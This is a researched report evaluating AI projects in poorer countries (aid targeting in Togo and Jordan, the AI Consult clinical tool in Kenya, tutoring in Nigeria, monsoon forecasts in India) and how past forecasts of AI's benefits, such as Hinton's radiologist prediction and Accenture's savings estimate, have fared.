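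The choice between phone records and questionnaires depends mostly on the budget for each household screened. If a questionnaire costs $4, the median in earlier studies, a programme with $4 per household that used questionnaires would have nothing left to give away. At that price, phone selection does better on budgets below about $15 per household if it is as accurate as it was in Bangladesh, and below about $51 if it is as accurate as it was in Togo. Of 95 countries, 66 spend more than $51 per household on cash aid, so they would do better with questionnaires in either case. The ten that spend less than $15 would do better with phone selection, and the best choice for the other 19 depends on how accurate phone records are there.

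### Complaints about Jordan's cash programme

Jordan's Takaful programme, which the World Bank helps to fund, automates selection without using phone or satellite data. It combines an application form with data from 37 government agencies, and an algorithm then ranks eligible families using 57 indicators. In 2022 the programme gave 120,000 households regular payments of $56 to $192 a month.

Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews, including 36 with people or families who had applied for aid. Some thought owning a car had counted against them, although they needed it to fetch water. High use of electricity or water can also make a family seem less poor. Only Jordanian citizens count toward household size, so if a Jordanian woman has a foreign husband and children, her family is recorded as smaller than it is. One father, who spent more than the 250 dinars a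 month he earned, said he could submit his form only after lowering his stated expenses to match his income.

The World Bank replied that Takaful was "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty reduction programs" in Jordan. The National Aid Fund, which runs it, said that applicants could list expenses up to about 20% above their income and that none of the 57 indicators would exclude a family by itself. But it acknowledged that having a car less than five years old automatically excludes a family, and it refused to publish the full list of indicators and their weights. The government defended the method by saying that it sorts households into 1,000 levels, according to The Intercept's *Algorithm Used in Jordanian World Bank Aid Program Stiffs the Poorest* (2023), but a fine scale does not make the ranking accurate.

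The interviews show how the rules can misjudge a family, but not how often this happens. The Bank could also be right that Takaful does better than Jordan's other programmes, even if it misses many poor people. Human Rights Watch wants the Bank to stop funding such rankings and support benefits for all children, older people and people with disabilities. It cites an estimate that a modest package of these benefits would cost Jordan less than 1% of GDP in the first year. Aiken and colleagues calculated in their study of Novissi that well-designed selection does more good than equal payments to everyone, but they assumed a fixed budget of about $26 per applicant. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the budget can grow.

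### How widely governments use these methods

Rankings like Jordan's are common. CHRGJ (2024), a human rights centre at New York University, lists similar programmes in countries including Morocco, Iraq, Egypt and Lebanon. Programmes that use phone records or satellite images to select recipients are much rarer. J-PAL counts more than 300,000 people and households worldwide who have received emergency cash through methods informed by the research in Togo. These include people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 12,800 households in a 2025 pilot in Malawi, where aid arrived in three and a half months instead of nine and operating costs fell by 40%. With Nigeria's million recipients, the total is roughly one for every thousand people who received cash aid in 2020.

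AI has partly succeeded in directing aid to poorer people, as promised. In rural Togo, it did this better than the geographic targeting options available at the time, but it has been used only on a small scale and still misses many of the poorest.

### Did the money improve people's lives?

Whether a programme selects poorer people is a separate question from whether the money helps them. Togo's rural programme included a randomised trial of 49,083 people whom the model had selected. The researchers assigned 27,673 to receive five monthly payments straight away. The other 21,410 received the same total from June 2021, without knowing in advance that they would. Interviewers questioned members of both groups in May, before the second group had been paid.

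The payments improved food security by 0.06 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. A gain of 0.06 would move someone from the middle of the group past about 2% of its members. That is a small benefit, but the payments came to less than $80 per person, and larger transfers elsewhere have had effects of similar size. People also rated their economic position slightly higher, though the evidence was weaker. Household wealth, measured by the questionnaire score, did not change detectably. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys to Evaluate the Impact* reports that the benefits were larger in Savanes, the northernmost region, but the researchers could not explain why.

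The researchers also tried to measure these gains from phone records alone, but mostly could not detect them. They could use the records to choose poor people for aid, but they still needed interviews to find out whether the money had helped.

The trial shows that cash helped the people the model selected, but not that they gained more than the people another method would have selected, because everyone in the trial had passed the same selection. The case for careful selection assumes that money does more good for poorer people. Aiken and colleagues found little evidence that the poorest recipients gained more than the others, though such a difference would have been hard to detect because all the recipients were poor. A direct test would randomise the selection method between areas and measure the welfare of everyone in them, including people who received nothing.

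## Have AI assistants helped patients, pupils and farmers in poorer countries?

Togo's Novissi programme used AI to decide who should receive money. Many other projects in poorer countries use it to advise clinicians, shopkeepers, pupils or farmers. Software that screens eyes or chest X-rays interprets one kind of image, while an assistant built on an LLM can comment on almost anything a user types. Its advice is cheap enough to offer where specialists and teachers are scarce.

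The most thoroughly tested of these assistants is AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Each time the officer finishes a section of the patient's electronic record, the software sends the text to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with instructions based partly on Kenyan guidelines. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow mark means there is advice, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can leave their decision unchanged.

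### The 2025 study of clinicians' errors

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported that clinicians with the AI Consult tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda and OpenAI ran the study, and OpenAI paid for it. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper's headline total is 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

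The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to grade the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. The rates for diagnostic errors were about 35% and 29%.

Physicians who graded the same visit often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.22 for treatment errors and 0.23 for diagnostic errors, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference than to create one. A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent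 improvement in care may therefore only reflect better note-writing.

The result also depended on a management campaign. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers, and the rate fell to 20%. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it before the campaign, a difference that could easily be chance, and 13% fewer once it was under way.

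Penda also called patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39% of them. Of those whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could also be due to chance. Patients' reports may be a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%).

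The study attracted wide attention. Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* against celebrating before the evidence was complete.

### The randomised trial of patients' health

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Agweyu and colleagues tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 52 officers at the 16 Penda clinics to work with it and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in.

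The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event, also without knowing the patient's group.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients seen with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 seen without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

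As in the Saudi sepsis trial, adjustment can reveal a benefit that the raw rates hide, this time because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients seen with AI Consult but only 9% of the others. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If the tool's users happened to work more often in clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

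| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both | 90 of 4,500 (2.0%) | 108 of 4,500 (2.4%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most of its users work in clinic B, where failures are more common. The trial's statistical model accounts for this by allowing each clinic and each clinical officer a separate underlying failure rate.

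The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it rests on few events. The 196 failures average about 12 per clinic, which is not many for estimating how the clinics differ. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these results are not independent, because this kind of model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another.

### Why a modest benefit is hard to detect

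The trial's precision was limited mainly because the researchers chose a sample only large enough to detect a fall in the rate of treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few interventions in primary care halve that rate. The paper attributes the limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than expected, but the researchers had planned for a rate of 2% without the tool, and that is what they found.

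If the tool reduces failures by 23%, from 2% to about 1.5%, there would be about 93 failures among 4,650 patients without it and 72 among 4,650 patients with it. Chance could easily produce or hide a gap of 21. Using the trial's allowance for similarity between patients who see the same clinician, researchers would need about 39,000 patients to detect the reduction reliably. If treatment failed for 20% of patients instead of 2%, they would need only about 3,200 to detect the same relative reduction.

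Rarer outcomes need even larger trials. Only 14 patients seen with the tool and 17 seen without it died or were hospitalized. The researchers estimated that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, put the number needed to detect a meaningful difference at about 139,000, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

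There may also be little benefit to find. Physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial. Most of those errors evidently caused no failure that anyone noticed within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, said in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment.

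A benefit can also take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, Njeri listened to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If Njeri had missed the defect, a telephone call two weeks later might well have found only that the boy had recovered from a cold.

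### Better notes, and advice that clinicians often set aside

Agweyu and colleagues also had the physicians grade 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher, and the odds of a comprehensive note were 68% higher. This supports the 2025 finding with a separate panel and without funding from OpenAI, although OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help. (The Gates Foundation paid for the trial.)

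Checks on specific decisions were less encouraging. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of the feverish patients checked in the AI group and 79% in the other group. The two groups also showed no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so they could have missed a real improvement.

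The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the clinicians' decision to follow or depart from the advice was justified in only 28% of cases. Unlike Penda in the 2025 study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool, so a clinic that encouraged its staff to use it might see a larger effect.

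Running the model cost $0.04 per patient, and antibiotic spending was about $0.15 per patient lower with the tool. The $0.04 excludes the cost of building, maintaining and supervising the system, so these figures don't show whether the tool saved money overall. The researchers found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

They concluded that AI Consult was safe but did not reduce treatment failure, and that "any benefit, if present, is probably modest". The 2025 claim of fewer errors has held up reasonably well, but the evidence does not support a claim that the tool makes patients healthier.

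The result might differ at other clinics. Penda already audited its clinicians and had used simpler electronic reminders since 2019, so a less well-run clinic might have more to gain, but it might also be less able to keep the software working and persuade staff to use it. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a better one would not by itself stop clinicians from disregarding advice, since the physicians already considered 92% of GPT-4o's urgent advice acceptable.

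### A plan to predict famines

In September 2018 the World Bank (2018) announced the Famine Action Mechanism with the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services. The technology companies would help develop AI models called Artemis to forecast food crises, and the forecasts would trigger funding that donors had agreed in advance. The Bank said earlier action would save lives and cut humanitarian costs by up to 30%. The partners planned to begin in a few countries and eventually cover the world, but gave no date. Axios' *AI predicts famine to save lives — and productivity* (2018) named South Sudan, Niger, Mali, Chad and Somalia as the test countries.

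Critics doubted that prediction was the main problem. The Monkey Cage's *The World Bank is launching a new famine warning system* (2018) pointed out that donors and aid organisations already had early warning systems, while responses to food crises were chronically underfunded. The World Bank's plan addressed funding as well as forecasting, so the objection applies mainly to the forecasting, which was the part that involved AI.

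The World Bank's later description, *Famine Action Mechanism (FAM)*, written around 2020, is much more modest. It says that the partnership had "explored the use of statistical models" and calls this work preliminary. It does not list the technology companies as partners. The partnership had helped to shape a new World Bank fund for early responses and a plan for early action in Somalia, both of which address the shortage of money that the critics had identified. The document repeats the 30% saving, but as a general estimate for acting early, not as a result of the project.

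No published evaluation shows that the AI forecasts triggered any aid or prevented a famine, so the promise was never tested. In December 2025 the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Addressing Food Insecurity Where It Matters Most* (2025) set out plans to evaluate the Bank's food security work from 2016 to 2025, a period that includes the project. Meanwhile, the US aid agency USAID has withdrawn its support from FEWS NET, one of the existing warning systems on which the project was meant to build, according to Devex's *Will the world's next famine go unseen?*

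### Business advice by WhatsApp

Researchers hoped that AI could give small businesses in poorer countries personal advice that usually requires a paid consultant or a mentor. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested this with 640 Kenyan business owners in 2023. Half received a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others received a standard business guide, which almost nobody used. The researchers then surveyed both groups about revenue and profits four times over two months.

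On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The best estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. But owners whose businesses were doing better than the median before the trial gained about 15%, while the others did about 8% worse. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards.

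The two groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Owners of weaker businesses were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which can reduce profits if the business needs neither. Owners of stronger ones chose more specific ideas, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of the messages and surveys, so it is less certain than the difference in performance.

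The trial is a fair test of a 2023 assistant, though the owners reported their own performance figures. It followed them for at most two months, and no later evaluation has shown whether the gap between stronger and weaker businesses lasted or whether newer models would narrow it.

### AI tutoring in Nigeria

World Bank staff wrote in January 2025 that pupils in a tutoring pilot in Edo State, Nigeria, had made nearly two years of typical progress in six weeks. The pupils were in their first year of senior secondary school. They had practised English after school in 2024 with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that ran on GPT-4, with teachers guiding the sessions.

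*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a 2025 working paper by De Simone and colleagues, reports a trial that randomised pupils who had volunteered. English scores were 0.23 standard deviations higher among pupils offered the programme, enough to move a pupil in the middle of the class past about 9% of classmates. The better-known figure of 0.31 comes from a test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. Pupils in the programme also did better in their ordinary end-of-year exams, which covered much more than the sessions had.

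The pupils did learn more, but the comparison group had no extra classes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from several additional hours of supervised English. A fairer test would give the other pupils the same hours with a teacher or an ordinary textbook. The gain also equals "two years" partly because pupils in many poorer countries learn little in a normal school year. This trial remains the main evidence on the programme, and it ended too soon to show whether the gains lasted.

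### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farmers who sow at the first rain can lose their seedlings if a dry spell follows. In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers text messages forecasting when the monsoon would start. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reported that AI accurately predicted the start of the rains up to four weeks ahead.

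*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team made the forecasts. They combined two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a statistical model of what a farmer would expect without a forecast. That expectation changes during the season because farmers can see whether the monsoon has begun. In one region, the chance of it arriving in the week after 26 June is 9% based on past dates alone, but 42% for a farmer who can see that it has not yet begun.

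At longer lead times, the AI models alone did not reliably beat this simple updating, so the team did not send out the AI forecasts by themselves. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast's error one week ahead (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened) was about 15% lower than that of the updated expectation. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but remained positive at four weeks. In 2025, when the monsoon stalled on its way north, the combined forecast's error was about 20% lower than that of a forecast based only on past dates, though this is an easier standard to beat.

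Better forecasts may not make farmers better off. Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge forecasts by whether farmers change their decisions, rather than by yields or profits in a single season. A cautious farmer might sensibly buy drought-resistant seed that yields less in a normal year, and the choice would look like a mistake if the rains were good. This is a strong argument against relying on one harvest, but treating changed decisions as success assumes that farmers understand the forecasts correctly. It also gives little indication of how large the benefit is. Trials covering several seasons could measure both the changes in decisions and the size of the benefit.

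There is some evidence that farmers respond to forecasts. In an earlier randomised trial in the Indian state of Telangana, which used a different long-range forecast, farmers planted more land and spent 34% more before harvest if the forecast season was longer than they had expected, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025). The report also cites a trial in Maharashtra in which text messages about weather and markets did not change farmers' behaviour.

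The 2025 programme included a randomised trial in the state of Odisha, described in PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. PxD, a charity that sends advice to farmers' phones, and its partners surveyed 1,007 farmers in areas that received voice calls as well as texts and 1,051 in areas that received only texts. They asked about planting decisions, crop losses and yields. PxD lists the trial as completed, but no results have appeared. Both groups were sent the texts, so the results will show what voice calls add to text messages but not how much the forecasts themselves help farmers.

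The programme is expanding anyway. In March 2026 AgriTimes reported that the Indian government planned to build local forecasts into a national system that year. The Chicago team was working with Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria and planned to add ten more countries in 2026, according to *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*. In the same article, the plant scientist Arun Shanker warned that farmers could lose their seedlings and part of the season if an early forecast was wrong.

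### Who gained, and what lasted

| Project | Outcome measured | Verdict | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Treatment failure | Kept for fewer errors, not kept for better health | Penda still used it in 2026, and Mateen hopes to spread it worldwide |
| Famine forecasts | None | Never tested | Financing work continued without a reported AI trigger |
| Business advice | Revenue and profit | Not kept on average | No published follow-up |
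| AI tutoring | Test scores | Partly kept | Lasting effect unknown |
| Monsoon forecasts | None published | Kept for better forecasts, never tested for farmers' welfare | Expanding in India and abroad |

The projects that have spread, or that their promoters most want to spread, do not have the best evidence of improving people's lives. The monsoon forecasts reached tens of millions of people before anyone had published their effect on harvests. The tutoring trial measured an outcome and found a clear gain, but it was only a small pilot.

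Where researchers compared groups of users, those who started ahead tended to gain more. This was true of the Kenyan businesses and the Nigerian pupils. Pupils with higher initial scores benefited most, although girls gained more than boys. An assistant that lets users choose which advice to follow may favour those who already know enough to choose well.

None of these trials focused on the very poorest. The typical Kenyan business owner in the study had a college degree, and the Nigerian pupils had already reached senior secondary school. Insurance covered more than half of the visits in Penda's 2025 study. Most of the Indian farmers were registered in a government scheme for landowners, so landless farm labourers would not have received the forecasts.

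## How are forecasts of AI's benefits made, and how have they scored?

Most of the promises so far concerned one product or project. Forecasts about a whole profession, a national health system or AI in general usually come from one of four methods.

| Method | How it works | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from test accuracy | Software matches experts on a test, so the forecaster expects it to take over their work | The test covers only part of the work, often under easier conditions |
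| Adding up savings by task | The forecaster estimates what AI could save on each task and adds the figures | The estimates depend on guesses about adoption, and saving time does not always save money |
| Asking experts | Researchers survey specialists and take the middle answer | Experts on AI may know little about the work it is meant to change, and they can all be wrong in the same direction |
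| Setting a political target | A government picks a desirable result and a date | The number may reflect hopes more than evidence, and the politicians have usually left office by the date |

### "Stop training radiologists now"

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, made the best-known forecast about medical AI by extrapolating from test accuracy. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

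The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether AI would learn to diagnose from images. But whether hospitals would then need fewer radiologists also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans doctors would order, both outside his field.

The advice was wrong. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology jobs, 1,470 of them advertised for more than 60 days. That count comes from a recruitment company, which benefits from talk of a shortage, but other figures support it. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, according to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. At the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, the radiology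 staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, as Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reported. (The shortage of about 600 people around San Francisco that Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, describes is of technologists, who take the images. Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read them.)

Training a radiologist takes five or six years after medical school, so if programmes had followed the advice in 2016, hospitals would have started to run short in about 2021 and could not have fixed the shortage quickly.

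### Why demand for radiologists rose

Hinton has twice corrected his forecast about radiologists. In 2025 he told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was more critical in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), calling the forecast "a bad prediction". One reason he gave was that health care is "elastic", meaning that when scans become cheaper to read, doctors order more of them. In a longer extract in Bolt's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he also admitted that he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who "never talked to people".

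Hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s was a precedent for elastic demand. Mousa reports that at one hospital in Vancouver, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. American use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

But AI probably explains little of the recent growth. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, but only about 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York. It attributes the growth to an ageing population and to doctors who order scans partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Radiology Business (2026) reported that the turnaround time for interpreting images had more than doubled in a decade. If faster reading had caused the extra demand, turnaround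 should not have slowed so much.

Hinton's second reason is stronger. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that and the rest of the work grew in proportion to the number of scans, a hospital would need 64% as many radiologists for the same number of scans. Scans would have to increase by 56% (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56) to keep all its current radiologists employed. Demand has grown that much before, but nobody could be sure it would again. The advice therefore failed partly because AI has not yet taken over interpretation.

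Radiologists who do little except read scans are more exposed to replacement by AI. iKang, a Chinese company that interprets 7 to 8 million images a year from routine check-ups, now uses AI for the first reading and employs fewer radiologists as a result, according to *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026). Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the largest public hospital system in the United States may soon replace some of its radiologists.

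### Can AI read scans better than radiologists?

AI can perform as well as physicians on some well-defined tasks, such as finding tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Knowable Magazine concludes that Hinton was right that AI would match or exceed physicians' performance. Gans thinks the forecast was right in its direction but has not completely come true.

The evidence fits Gans's view better. Most radiology products detect one finding in one type of image. About 60% of products are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American scans, and accuracy can fall when a product is used at a new hospital. Products on the market also lag behind the best models, partly because a retrained model needs new approval, so AI may be able to do more in 2026 than these products can. The technical forecast has partly come true. AI now outperforms radiologists on some kinds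 of scan, but there is no comparable evidence for the full range they read.

A radiologist can improve on software's results even when the software finds more on its own. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives Knowable Magazine the example of software that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. Together they would miss only 0.5% (5% × 10%) if their misses were unrelated and the radiologist kept every correct finding from both.

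### Accenture's $150 billion

Consultancies often forecast by adding up savings. In 2017, Accenture estimated in *Artificial Intelligence* that ten uses of AI could "potentially create $150 billion in annual savings" for American health care by 2026.

| Use | Estimated value per year by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Robot-assisted surgery (orthopaedic only) | $40 billion |
| Virtual nursing assistants | $20 billion |
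| Help with administrative work | $18 billion |
| Fraud detection | $17 billion |
| Fewer dosage errors | $16 billion |
| Connected machines | $14 billion |
| Finding participants for clinical trials | $13 billion |
| Preliminary diagnosis | $5 billion |
| Automated image diagnosis | $3 billion |
| Cybersecurity | $2 billion |
| Total | $148 billion |

Image diagnosis accounts for about three quarters of the AI devices cleared by the FDA but only 2% of the forecast total, while orthopaedic robots alone account for more than a quarter of that total. Even excellent results from scan-reading software would therefore do little to confirm the forecast.

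Accenture wrote that it had consulted experts, health providers, insurers and technologists, and had looked at market trends and clinical studies. It assessed each use's impact, likelihood of adoption and value to the health economy. An estimate of this kind usually takes a form such as

annual saving = current spending on the task × share that AI could save × share of providers who adopt it.

Accenture did not publish these inputs for any of the ten uses. It gave no range of uncertainty and did not say whether it had subtracted the cost of the AI. It did give a few supporting figures, including a 21% shorter hospital stay with robotic surgery. Its claim that AI could save 20% of nurses' time is credited to Sense.ly, a company that sold a virtual nurse.

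The report also treats benefits and savings as the same thing. Accenture estimated that administrative tools would save doctors 17% of their working time. A clinic saves money only if it then pays for fewer hours. If the doctors see more patients instead, the patients may benefit, but total spending could rise. Similarly, if the cost of each radiology scan fell by 20% and doctors ordered 30% more scans, total spending on scans would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

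The forecast is rated "never tested" because nobody appears to have measured how much these ten uses saved in 2026. National totals would not reveal it, because $150 billion is less than 3% of American health spending, which exceeds $5 trillion a year. Researchers would have to compare the cost of care with and without each use, subtract the price of the technology, and multiply the result by actual adoption. They would also have to avoid counting the same saving twice, since a virtual nurse and a diagnostic program could both be credited with the same avoided visit.

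### The UK's cancer target for 2033

In May 2018 the British prime minister, Theresa May, set a target of using AI to help diagnose at least 50,000 more people a year with prostate, ovarian, lung or bowel cancer at an early stage instead of a late one. About 22,000 fewer people would die of cancer each year by 2033, according to the UK government's *PM to set out ambitious plans to transform outcomes* (2018). Software would compare people's genes, habits and medical records with national data to identify likely cases, sometimes before clear symptoms appeared.

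The two figures imply that an earlier diagnosis would prevent a death in 44% of cases (22,000 ÷ 50,000). The announcement gives no source for this rate. Holyrood's *Artificial intelligence could save lives of 22,000 cancer patients a year* defines the target differently, as 22,000 fewer people dying within five years of diagnosis. That is easier to achieve, because an earlier diagnosis starts the five years sooner, so deaths within five years could fall without anyone living longer. For example, someone who dies of lung cancer in 2032 is counted if doctors found the cancer in 2029, but not if they found it in 2026.

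It is too early to judge the target, since seven years remain, and there appears to be no public count of people diagnosed earlier because of AI. A rise in early diagnoses would not by itself show that the target had been met, because an ageing population has more cancers of every stage. Researchers would need to estimate how many people would otherwise have been diagnosed late, and how much of the change was due to AI rather than, for example, a new screening programme. The target's four cancers do not include breast cancer, where AI has some of its best evidence, although the UK government's *Improving cancer diagnosis with AI and big data* (2018) discussed breast cancer later that year.

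The government also had a broader aim, to "transform" the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of diseases such as cancer, diabetes and dementia by 2030 (Flood, 2018, *PM calls on AI to help British cancer sufferers*). This aim cannot be scored without a definition of "transform".

### Forecasts of what AI can do

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities, by contrast, have mostly been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

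| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of a survey of AI researchers in December 2024) | 2026 |

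The last row shows how badly wrong a survey's forecast can be, even with more than 1,000 respondents who have all published at leading AI conferences.

Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because he gave too little weight to a speed-up in progress that began in 2024. He also misjudged exponential growth. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it next reaches 8% and then 16%, while someone who adds two points each time expects 6% and then 8%.

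Other reviews had less one-sided results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast of AI's 2025 test scores was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Progress was slower than predicted in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, first calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

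### How both errors can happen at once

Neither test scores nor revenue show whether patients benefit, so a forecaster can underestimate the AI and still overestimate the benefit. Here is an invented example:

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI gets right | 80% | 95% |
| Clinics that use it | 90% | 30% |
| Correct answers that improve a patient's treatment | 90% | 50% |
| Cases in which a patient benefits | 65% | 14% |

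The last row is the product of the other three. The AI turned out better than expected, but the benefit was less than a quarter of the forecast. In this example, even perfect AI would have raised the benefit only from 14% to 15%.

Feedback probably matters too. Forecasters of test scores often learn within a year how far off they were, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected his early mistakes. Accenture was forecasting nine years ahead, with no agreed way to measure the result, so it had little chance to learn from its forecast.

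This contrast has exceptions. Hinton's technical forecast in 2016 was too optimistic about AI's abilities, and Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The medical forecasts also date from 2016 to 2018, while most of Todd's examples were made since late 2024. These forecasts do not prove that people always overestimate social effects. The overestimates may come mainly from people with a reason to promote the technology.

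### Incentives and "potential" savings

Accenture advises health companies on technology. In its report, it told them that those who seized the opportunity would "leapfrog competitors" and listed staff to contact. A larger estimate makes better advertising, and customers are unlikely to hold the firm to it nine years later. May's government announced its target in a speech about its industrial strategy and left office in 2019, 14 years before the deadline. Such incentives don't make a forecast wrong, but they are a good reason to ask how a number was calculated. Hinton explains his own mistake differently, saying he knew too little about the job.

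Forecasters can reasonably argue that "potential" savings are not a prediction. Accenture wrote that AI "can potentially" save $150 billion, and hospitals' failure to save that much doesn't refute an estimate of what is possible. Such estimates can help people decide which uses deserve research. A government may likewise set an ambitious target to encourage effort without believing that success is likely.

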